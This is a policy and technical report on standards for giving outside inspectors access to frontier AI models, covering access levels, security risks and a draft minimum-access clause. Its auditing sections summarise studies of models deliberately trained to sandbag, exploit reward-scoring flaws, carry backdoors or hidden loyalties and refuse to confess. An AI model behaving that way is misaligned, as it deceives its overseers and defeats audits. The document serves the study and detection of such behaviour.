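# Technical standards for transparent and secure access to frontier AI models, and who would coordinate them

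## The proposal for a shared standard of inspection

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most are large language models, programs that take in text and calculate what text should come next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies behind the leading American models, sell access over the internet and keep the models on machines they control. An outside researcher or auditor can send a question and read the reply, but cannot see the calculation that produces it. A technical standard for access would set out, for all developers, what outsiders may observe and alter inside a running model, and how the developer protects the model from theft during that access. In March 2025, four researchers at American universities and AI organisations made the case for such a standard to the United States government. Their argument shows most of the problems that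 anyone drafting the standard now faces, including a few they did not address.

### What there is to inspect

Suppose a model receives the words "The capital of France is" and has to score candidates for the next word. It first turns the words into numbers. For simplicity, assume that only two of these matter, 3 for "capital" and 2 for "France". A unit in the middle of the model multiplies the 3 by 0.5 and the 2 by 2, then adds the results to get 5.5. A later step multiplies 5.5 by 0.4, which gives "Paris" a score of 2.2.

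The multipliers 0.5, 2 and 0.4 are parameters, also known as weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every sentence. The 5.5 is an activation, which depends on the sentence. If "Italy", with the number −1, replaces "France", the same unit yields −0.5 and the score for "Paris" drops to −0.2. A gradient measures sensitivity. Raising the activation by one raises the score for "Paris" by 0.4, so the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is 0.4.

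Someone who can access the activations can also change them. She might run the Italy sentence, replace −0.5 with 5.5 and see whether the score for "Paris" rises back to 2.2. It must in the toy model, but in a real model thousands of other units also affect the answer, so the score may not rise. If it jumps, that is evidence that this unit carries the information about the country. Computational transparency is the ability both to observe the calculation as it runs and to alter it.

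A closed service offers neither. The developer's machines produce all three kinds of number during a request, or could compute them, but the interface returns only text and sometimes a few of the final scores. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the parameters and the model's design, so anyone who downloads them can rerun any sentence, read every activation and compute every gradient.

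Publication is also irreversible. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters Stability AI released. People used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to undo the damage because so many copies were in circulation. Being able to download a model does not guarantee that a researcher can use it. Bau notes that above roughly 100 billion parameters, most academics cannot meet the hardware and engineering demands of experiments, and a model with a trillion parameters needs several terabytes of GPU memory.

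A compromise would show outsiders the activations and gradients but withhold the parameters. This is hard because activations and gradients also contain information about the parameters. In the toy example, an outsider who knows the input numbers and sees the two activations, 5.5 and −0.5, can solve two equations for the two unknown multipliers, 0.5 and 2. The gradient is equal to the third parameter. Real models have billions of parameters and steps that do not reduce to multiplying and adding, so recovering their parameters this way would take an enormous number of observations. A standard of this kind still has to limit how much information about the parameters outsiders receive.

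### The argument of March 2025

*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) is a six-page paper offered to the officials then developing the federal AI Action Plan. Its title reflects that audience, and its argument is primarily about American leadership and secondarily about safety.

The proposal starts from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. It compares interpretability to biochemistry. The companies that dominate medicine got there by understanding genes and chemistry, and would have fallen behind if they had relied on breeding and guesswork. According to the proposal, the most valuable thing in AI will probably be knowledge that no human yet has. This might be a clever solution or a new way to deceive the user, and nobody can write a test for it in advance.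 The proposal's best example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion. The proposal also cites Evo 2, a model of biological sequences. Scientists have found tens of thousands of internal features in Evo 2 and are now searching them for insights into genomics.

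These examples show that looking inside a model can be useful, but they show less about who has to do it. Tom McGrath, one of the four, worked on understanding AlphaZero as an employee of Google DeepMind, so the chess example supports developers studying their own models at least as well as it supports giving outsiders access. The memo says that interpretability will take years more innovation than training did and needs many startups. That may be right, but the memo asserts it more than it argues for it. Bau's earlier memo gives a better reason for outside access, which is that a small circle of insiders will be poorly placed to notice problems nobody anticipated.

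The proposal next argues that interpretability requires computational transparency. In the narrow sense this is close to a truism, since nobody can study a calculation without access to it. The proposal also claims that "with the right tools, no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". That claim depends on the tools, and the proposal describes current techniques as being at an early stage. A full printout of a model's activations is a very long list of numbers. A standard can guarantee that inspectors get those numbers, but it would be a mistake to present it as guaranteeing that they will understand them.

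The paper also criticizes American companies. It says that OpenAI has provided no computational transparency and that Meta is the only large US provider that publishes large models. Entrepreneurs who might build interpretability products hold back because they cannot count on access. China appears to be settling on open parameters, and the paper predicts that its open community will beat the closed American one.

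The paper therefore proposes that developers open *inference*, the running of a finished model on an input, while keeping the training process and the parameters secret. Outsiders would send their code to the machines that hold the model, and the host would monitor what the code does there and cap how much they download. The paper cites the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded research service, as a demonstration. NDIF is a weaker demonstration than the paper suggests because, by Bau's own account, its initial mission was to serve large open models such as Meta's Llama 3, whose parameters anyone could already download. It can show that the interface works, but it hardly tests the protection against theft, since an attacker has little reason to steal what is free. According to the caption of the paper's diagram, the arrangement "precludes copying", but the text makes only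 the defensible claim that it minimises the risk.

They base much of this on an analogy with the early internet. They write that twenty-five years earlier, AOL controlled access for millions of users, was worth $350 billion and looked invincible. In their account, it lost because it bet on controlling access, and the winners were companies such as Google and Amazon that made the open web useful to people. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are repeating AOL's mistake.

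The web analogy is good rhetoric but a shaky guide to drafting a standard. On the web, the server's code stays secret, while anyone can see and copy the page it sends. The diagram matches that page to an open-weight model, which can also be copied. The text instead matches it to the NDIF arrangement, in which outsiders send their code to the server. Google and Amazon also kept their own servers closed, so an executive at a closed AI company could read the same history and conclude that her firm can do the same.

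The memo ends with three recommendations:

1. Federal science and defence agencies should fund interpretability research, with NDIF named as the leading example.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that coordinates technical standards, should set up a working group on AI interpretability and control.
3. The National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense should build computing facilities for interpretability research and allocate time on them to qualified researchers.

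The largest gap in the plan is that none of these measures obliges a closed developer to do anything. The plan responds to companies' refusal to give access by offering money, a committee and computers, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to use. It may assume that firms would join once a safe method existed, but it does not state this.

Three of the four also stood to gain from its adoption, as their biographies in the memo show. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, directs NDIF. McGrath is chief scientist and co-founder of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that contracts with AI companies and governments to audit models. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the least direct interest. These interests have since grown. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic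 of the evaluation industry, reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, a month after the memo, and that OpenAI announced Goodfire as an "embedded assessor" of its own work in November 2026. The argument still deserves a hearing, because people who build inspection tools are the most likely to know what inspection needs, but their interests are a reason to read the phrase "NDIF standard" as one supplier's bid and to ask what a rival design would look like.

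### Two claims that have aged

The memo's picture of the market was a snapshot, and parts of it faded within months.

Several organizations besides Meta release large models openly, contrary to the claim that it "stands alone." In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the larger of which runs on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI kept its flagship models closed. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that tracks open models, lists the two beside work from Nvidia, ServiceNow and Stanford. Nvidia has since become the main American developer of open models. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, ranks Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra as the highest-scoring open model from the United States. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI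 from China* adds the start-ups Arcee and Poolside, and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open model in July 2026. Reflection AI followed with Beam, as Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* reported, and Amazon released its first open-weight model around the start of December.

Meta stopped being a pure example of an open-weight developer when it changed course after Llama 4's poor reception in 2025. By August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, it had published Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model for personal computers. It planned to release the parameters of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2, but had not yet done so.

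The other dated claim concerns reasoning models, which work through a long internal monologue before they answer. The claim, made in March 2025, was that interpretability research on such models centred on DeepSeek R1, from China, because Chinese reasoning models were the only ones whose internals researchers could examine. That reason stopped being true in August 2025 with the release of the two gpt-oss models, which NVIDIA describes as open-weight reasoning models. The releases alone don't show whether researchers switched to them. Researchers may have had good reason not to, since Mint still found Chinese open models outperforming American ones in 2026.

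The evidence is mixed on the prediction that open China would beat closed America. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* cites a count for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, in which Chinese laboratories produced 75 per cent of the text over two weeks in late 2026 and American ones 17 per cent. The same article puts the American share of AI app downloads at 81 per cent in the third quarter. Both figures measure popularity rather than which country's laboratories understand their models better.

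Outsiders can now examine American reasoning models, some of them very large, without permission, but they still cannot examine the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which remain closed. This premise is narrower than the memo's original one, and arguably stronger. Studying gpt-oss may be enough for a scientist who wants to know how reasoning models work in general, but it does not help an auditor who has to say whether a particular closed model, used by millions of people, hides something that its answers do not reveal. Each new American open-weight release therefore weakens the memo's argument from national competitiveness but not its argument from accountability, so a drafter in 2026 would do better to build on accountability.

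### What kind of standard

Bau and colleagues use "standard" loosely, to mean NDIF's method of sending code to a model, the "technical standards for computational transparency and model security" they want NIST to develop, and something they want the whole American industry to adopt. Anyone drafting a standard has to distinguish these meanings, because a document can succeed as one kind of standard and fail as another.

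A common interface specifies the format of requests and replies. If two hosts implement it, an experiment written for one will run on the other, and anyone can check this by running it on both. Bau described such an interface in 2024 as a uniform method of interacting with models, on which researchers could build shared tools.

A minimum level of security sets requirements that both hosts and inspectors must meet. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists possible requirements: computing environments from which nobody can export data, login credentials that expire automatically, and background screening of the evaluators' staff. These measures have to be tested through an audit or an attempted break-in, because an experiment can run smoothly even when security is poor.

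The third sense is a set of requirements that an organisation can pass or fail, together with someone entitled to judge whether it has met them, which is called conformity assessment. The requirements might include an interface and a minimum level of security, or might concern something else altogether. AEF-1, from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence of outside evaluations and includes a checklist. Evaluators publish completed checklists with their own reports, which is disclosure but not certification. An evaluator could meet every item on the checklist without seeing any of a model's activations. The memo's NIST working group would codify practices and research priorities, but the memo names nobody to check whether a developer follows them.

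In May 2026 there was no shared standard in any of these senses. Hurel and colleagues, in a report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, concluded that "there was no international shared standard or framework" for third-party access to frontier models. Decisions about access were ad hoc, and even the vocabulary differed from one agreement to the next. Google supported the project, which relied on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, so it was not a systematic survey. That hardly matters on this point, because the participants came from evaluators, governments and AI companies, and some of them would have been working under a usable standard if one had existed.

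Several documents have appeared since, but as far as published material shows, none of them fills the gap. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links ten governments and the bodies they set up to test AI, issued a best-practice document on automated evaluations, which does not cover access to model internals. In September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, including Schwettmann and Hadfield-Menell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees. They say AEF-1 has seen early adoption and that far more work is necessary. The adopters they link to are all evaluators, and none is a developer.

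Governments have mostly written rules for their own access. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no public criteria exist for becoming such a partner. Draft European rules would allow the deepest access. As the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, described the draft in April, the European Commission would have the right to inspect a model's parameters, its hosting infrastructure and its state as it runs. This right would belong to a regulator, whereas the memo proposed one for researchers and start-ups.

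Companies have also begun to act, through individual agreements. In September, six of them signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that those evaluators had no uniform set of rules. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. This access may well be deeper than any standard would have secured by then, but it is a private arrangement between one developer and one evaluator, so researchers cannot use it to get access to another developer's model.

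## Deciding what inspectors must be able to see and do

AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access", and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses a similar phrase, "sufficient access". Both are of little help to an engineer deciding which functions to switch on, because access can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the parameters. Drafters therefore have to specify which kinds of access an inspector gets. It helps to start from the conclusions the inspector wants to be able to state at the end of the inspection.

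### From purpose to access

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The inspector needs to find the most the model can do, and safety training makes this harder because a refusal can look much like ignorance. She needs a version without that training, known as a helpful-only model, and she needs the developer to turn off the filters that screen requests and replies. The reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem, helps her tell whether the model failed or declined. She also needs fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on examples she chooses. This changes the parameters slightly and can bring out abilities that prompting did not reveal.

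In a safeguard test, an inspector attacks the product with its protections on. If she can't see the filters' outputs, she can't tell whether a filter or the model itself stopped her. OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided some of this access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the two companies gave the British and American government testing bodies several versions of their safeguards, along with design details, known weaknesses and filter scores.

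Searching for a hidden objective is harder to plan because the inspector does not know what she is looking for. The model may have picked up the objective in training, or somebody may have planted it. Descriptions of the training data give her leads, and the model's activations may point to a topic that never appears in its answers.

For basic interpretability research, the purpose behind the March 2025 memo, researchers need to see activations and gradients and to change activations during a run. They have little need for confidential reports or unreleased versions, but they need the same version to stay available because they can't repeat an experiment on a model the developer has withdrawn.

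*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts evaluation techniques by the depth of access each requires. Combining its list with Charnock and colleagues' list gives roughly the following. "Needed" means the inspection cannot support its main conclusion without the item.

| | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards | Hidden objectives | Interpretability research |
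|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Needed, in large samples | Needed, from the product as sold | Needed, with control of the prompt format | Needed |
| Reasoning traces | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Helpful |
| Activations | Helpful, as a check for deliberate underperformance | Helpful, for finding attacks | Helpful | Needed, to read and to change |
| Gradients | Helpful | Helpful, for finding attacks | Helpful, for finding planted triggers | Needed |
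| Fine-tuning | Needed | Needed where customers can fine-tune | Helpful | Helpful |
| Safeguard-free version | Needed | Needed, for comparison | Helpful | Not needed |
| Documents | System prompt, tools, the developer's own test results | Filter design, thresholds, known weaknesses | Training data and methods | Architecture |

Interpretability researchers may find "helpful" a stingy verdict on activations in the third column. The experiments described below are the reason for it.

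Interpretability researchers need the closest view of the model's computation but the fewest company secrets, and capability testers need nearly the reverse, so the columns can't be ranked from shallow to deep access.

### Two versions of the same three levels

Most proposals still divide access into increasing levels. Charnock and colleagues define three, each setting out what an inspector can do with the model, what the developer discloses and how much time the inspector has. Each level includes the ones above it in this table.

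| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs before release, versions from several points in training, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the inspector's data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, filter responses | Settings for tools and for running the model, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
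| AL3, white-box | All activations, gradients and raw word scores, fine-tuning towards a goal the inspector defines, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

A log-probability records how much probability a model assigned to a candidate word. Inspectors can use log-probabilities to estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer, without having to sample thousands of replies. This partly makes up for short inspections, which are common. For example, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

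Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in capability and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the result. In January 2026 they thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" but AL3 was still experimental, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They warn that one kind of access rarely replaces another. For example, a backdoor, a planted trigger that changes the model's behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs, even with the whole training set.

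Hurel and colleagues took over the three levels and crossed them with seven types of access:

- querying the model
- reading its internals
- changing its internals
- its configuration
- training and evaluation data
- the tools and software around it
- the machines it runs on

Hurel and colleagues use the same names for the access levels as Charnock and colleagues, but the contents differ somewhat. Charnock and colleagues put unedited reasoning traces in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put them in AL2. Hurel and colleagues also include a selection of activations in AL2. Charnock and colleagues list none there, although their own overview counts some activations as grey-box.

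The serious difference is at AL3, where Hurel and colleagues include reading and overwriting the parameters themselves, while Charnock and colleagues go no further than activations, gradients and word scores. A contract that promised "AL3 access" would therefore hand over the model under only one of these definitions. The whole March 2025 memo depends on that distinction. It calls for what Tlaie and Farrell name "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A standard would do better to list functions, as their definition does, than to cite a level.

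### How risky each kind of access is

Hurel and colleagues also rated how much each type of access contributes to each of eight security problems, and they call the result the Access–Risk Matrix. In the version below, "rebuilding" means learning enough about the developer's methods to make a similar model, and a dash means they gave no rating.

| Type of access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Jailbreak | Misuse | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Lingering access |
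|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
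| Evaluation data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Machines | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means that the access is a primary mechanism of the attack and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "Low" means that it contributes only indirectly. The team based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the views of experts at its workshops, who also commented on drafts between sessions. It calls the ratings "merely indicative" and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Because the ratings are expert judgements that are not based on probabilities, adding or multiplying them would not produce a meaningful result.

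Changing a model's internals ranks as the riskiest type of access, with four Highs. Someone with write access can remove the safety training or plant a backdoor directly, and the change then affects everyone who later uses that model, whereas someone with read-only access needs a further attack to do harm. The ranking is less convincing at the safe end, because Hurel and colleagues name querying and evaluation data as the safest types overall, yet configuration is the only row without a High.

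A bigger difficulty for this standard is that the matrix's rows combine functions with different risks. "Reading internals" covers both activations and parameters, but its High rating for theft refers to direct copying of the parameters. Activations reveal far less, and the matrix doesn't rate them separately. "Changing internals" covers both fine-tuning and editing activations. An edit to an activation lasts only until the run ends, whereas a fine-tuned model persists, though no customer uses it if the host fine-tunes a separate copy and deletes it afterwards. Interpretability research most needs to read and edit activations, and these two functions fall in the rows regarded as riskiest, largely because those rows also cover parameter access and fine-tuning. Anyone who uses the matrix to draft a standard should split both rows first.

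### Whether deeper access finds more

The best-known argument for giving inspectors access to a model's internals is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and others. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, an inspector who sees only outputs can try only a limited number of inputs, her assumptions shape which ones she tries, and she can easily misjudge what caused an answer. Casper and his colleagues called for white-box access and information about how the developer built the model. They also pointed out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an interface, an idea that reappeared in the memo a year later.

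Casper has since co-written both the paper by Charnock and colleagues and the auditing paper discussed below, so the agreement among these papers is less independent than it looks. The argument is also only about what inspectors could find. Researchers now test whether inspectors do find more by running auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and another group looks for it.

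Samuel Marks and others ran the first prominent game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams, not all with the same access, searched for the objective, and three found it. This is encouraging for auditing in general, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran with partners later that year. "Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test. One side prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the other side. In the first phase, the other side had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and use probes,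 which are simple detectors trained on activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

Two out of five is worse than guessing, and some of the improvement may also have come from the extra hours. Still, the results suggest which kinds of access mattered. The probes beat the methods that used only outputs and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also gave false alarms that the investigators could not resolve in time. Training worked better, as a single correct worked example restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. That is acceptable for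 an inspector who only wants to know how dangerous a model is. However, researchers had trained these models to underperform, and a model that does so strategically, without such training, might respond differently.

The largest comparison so far suggests the opposite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation. Each behaviour was implanted in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and each resulting model was then trained not to confess by one of two methods (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). A small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the inspector. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and it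 succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The team ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times per model.

With chat alone, the inspector succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised that to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. In each of them, a second model writes many varied prompts, and the target model continues raw text, completes an answer that somebody else has begun, or writes what the user would say next. The five white-box tools helped less. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but they made the inspector slightly worse on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool gained more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

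White-box tools helped the inspector with one model but not with another. With chat alone, the inspector found the first model's bias against regulation in 1 run of 16. This rose to 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable topics, and to 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain English. With each of two black-box tools, it was 15. The second model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers. No white-box tool helped the inspector find this behaviour, but with the best black-box tool the inspector found it in 15 runs of 16.

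This counts somewhat against access to internals, but the result depends on the inspector as well as the tools. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the inspector kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better inspector might have followed up on those features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as such agents improve. The evidence is also limited to narrow behaviours that the team planted deliberately.

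"Black-box" access here also includes more than a customer gets. To have the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, an inspector must control the hidden formatting that separates speakers in a conversation, which a chat window does not allow. Granting this control would take a developer very little effort and reveal no activations, so any minimum standard of access should include it.

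Current evidence most strongly supports using fine-tuning in capability tests and control of the prompt format in searches for hidden objectives. The case for access to activations in routine audits is weaker than the 2024 literature suggested, though interpretability research still requires it.

### Studying an open model instead

If activations are hard to get from a closed model, an inspector might study an open-weight model and assume that the closed one works the same way. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, all at Meta, tested how far that assumption holds in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

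Suppose a model reads a short passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Its log-odds are the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", so 3 means a confident yes and 0 means the two answers are equally likely. If the log-odds fall from 3 to 1 when the model is rerun without the passage's second sentence, that sentence has an attribution of 2. Two models can both answer yes but rely on different sentences.

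Log-odds are useful because they connect the model's output to its internal activations. Let *z* be the activations in the last layer and *v* the fixed direction along which "yes" and "no" differ. The log-odds are then exactly *z · v*. Deleting a sentence changes the activations by Δ*z*, so the sentence's attribution is Δ*z · v*, which depends on how large the change is and how closely it points along *v*.

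The team defined four measures. Each is an *r*², which is 1 if a straight-line fit predicts one model's numbers perfectly from the other's and 0 if it predicts nothing. The medians are for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

| Measure | What it compares | Median *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | The two models' log-odds | 0.72 |
| Attribution fidelity | The two models' attributions | 0.45 |
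| Mechanistic fidelity | Internal responses in two open models | Size of change 0.84, direction 0.20, attention 0.90 |
| Cross-level fidelity | The open model's internals against the other model's attributions | Size of change 0.11, direction 0.26, attention 0.002 |

Attention is the part of a model that determines which earlier words it draws on, and researchers have often treated it as a sign of which words are important to the model's output. Attention patterns were nearly identical across models and were almost no help in predicting which sentences changed the answer. An inspector who concluded that two models reason alike because they attend to the same words would be badly wrong. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72.

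Chlenski and colleagues qualify their headline finding that models agree on the answer more than on the reasons. Much of the agreement on answers arose because most of the models get most questions right. Among questions whose true answer is yes, the two agreement figures were close, at 0.50 and 0.43, and among those whose true answer is no they were closer still. The gap is therefore partly an artefact of pooling the two kinds of question. The attribution figure of 0.45, which measures agreement on reasons, is more reliable. Shuffled data scored 0.175 and repeated runs at least 0.913, so agreement on reasons is real but far from complete.

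A stand-in model can sometimes explain another model well. One test used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify which sentence of a passage had influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of cases where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for chance and 63 per cent for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other two-thirds of cases, Qwen's accuracy dropped to 47 per cent.

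That may be enough for a scientist with a general question, but not for an auditor. All the tests were classification tasks with a few fixed answers, whereas people mostly use these models to write open-ended text. Mechanistic fidelity also cannot be measured for a closed model, because measuring it requires the activations that the stand-in was supposed to replace.

The team also had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family, because users cannot see log-probabilities for either. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether an open model is a fair stand-in for some of the models they most want to understand. Requiring access to log-probabilities would fix this with little effort, but they too reveal something about a model's design, so the host would have to limit that access.

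### The case for asking less

A developer could argue that black-box access with good documents is enough for most audits, and the argument is stronger than advocates of deep access usually acknowledge. The most successful tools in AuditBench did not need access to the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their raw activations several times before the inspector could use them. Each extra function is also one more thing to secure. And much of what an auditor has to check is outside the model. Auditors need records and interviews to find out whether a company limits who can copy its parameters, or delays a release when its own policy says it should.

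A developer who says black-box access is enough would probably be right for most audits, if "black-box" means AL1 as Charnock and colleagues define it, with helpful-only versions, unedited reasoning traces and filters that the inspector can switch off. Access through the public interface is not enough, because an inspector who gets only refusals learns little about what the model can do.

Two problems remain even then. The company under audit supplies the documents, and an auditor who has nothing to check them against is only repeating the company's claims. And if a model might be underperforming on purpose, more outputs of the same kind don't settle whether it is, as the British game showed. Fine-tuning is the obvious remedy for the second problem, but it requires access beyond AL1.

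Most of the evidence on white-box methods comes from small or open models. Researchers need access to closed frontier models to show that the methods work on them, so requiring that proof before granting access would shut researchers out indefinitely. This is a good reason to give them access to activations even where auditors can do without it.

### Which claims need which access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access in proportion to the confidence their findings are meant to provide. It grades that confidence using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and draws conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, she takes less on trust and examines the whole company. At the highest level, she can rule out any deception by the company that would matter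 to the result. The paper recommends AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

The two scales measure different things, and a higher assurance level does not simply mean more access to activations. The claim "this version stayed below the danger threshold in our tests" belongs near the bottom of the assurance scale, but it needs a helpful-only version, reasoning traces and preferably fine-tuning. The auditor still has to trust that the company will release the version she tested. "This company follows its own safety policy, including for models it uses only internally" is closer to AAL-2. It requires governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company divides its computing power, and an auditor could support it without seeing any activations.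 "This company has not misled us about anything important" is an AAL-4 claim, which would require independent proof of which model the machines are running, in addition to everything else.

The claim that a model has no hidden objective doesn't belong on the scale, because no amount of access can currently support it. In the hardest AuditBench group, inspectors failed in most runs with every tool they had. An inspector who finds nothing can honestly report that result, which tools she used and for how long, and a standard should not encourage her to claim more.

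A minimum clause can put this into practice if it names functions instead of levels, ties them to a purpose, and distinguishes activations from parameters and temporary changes from lasting ones. The drafters would settle the figures in square brackets.

> **Minimum access**
>
> 1. Before releasing a frontier model, the host shall give an inspector at least [20] business days with:
>    - the version it intends to release, and a version without refusal training;
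>    - complete outputs and unedited reasoning traces, with log-probabilities as precise as this standard's output limits allow;
>    - control over all the text that enters the model, including the formatting that separates speakers;
>    - the ability to switch safety filters on and off and to see their verdicts;
>    - the system prompt, a description of the training data, and the methods and results of the developer's own tests.
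> 2. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the host shall also fine-tune a separate copy of the model on examples the inspector supplies, and delete that copy when the inspection ends.
> 3. For a search for hidden objectives, and for interpretability research, the host shall run the inspector's experiments on its own machines. It shall let her read and change activations at any layer and compute gradients with respect to them. Her changes shall last only for the run in which she makes them.
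> 4. For interpretability research, the host may offer a released version in place of the items in paragraph 1. It shall keep that version available and unchanged for at least [12] months.
> 5. Output limits may restrict how much data an inspector takes away, but shall not restrict which activations her experiment may use on the host's machines.
> 6. This clause does not entitle an inspector to read or copy the model's parameters.
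> 7. A host that withholds any of these items shall give its reasons in writing. The inspector may publish the refusal and name the conclusions she could not reach because of it.

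## Specifying how an inspector's experiment reaches the model

Under the minimum clause, the host runs the inspector's experiments on its own machines. Sending her the activations to analyze on her own machines would move far more data. Suppose she tests 32 prompts of 15 tokens (words or parts of words) each. If one layer of the model produces 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, that layer's activations fill about 4 megabytes. If she only wants to know how far a change moved the answer on each prompt, the result is 32 numbers, or 128 bytes. Sending the experiment to the model and returning only the result therefore cuts the traffic by a factor of about 30,000 and leaves much less data that could be stolen.

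### One request from code to result

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system of this kind. Researchers write experiments using NNsight, a free Python library, and NDIF runs them on a shared cluster.

One example uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment sets three neurons, which are single numbers among the activations inside layer 16, to 10 each at the last word of the prompt. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

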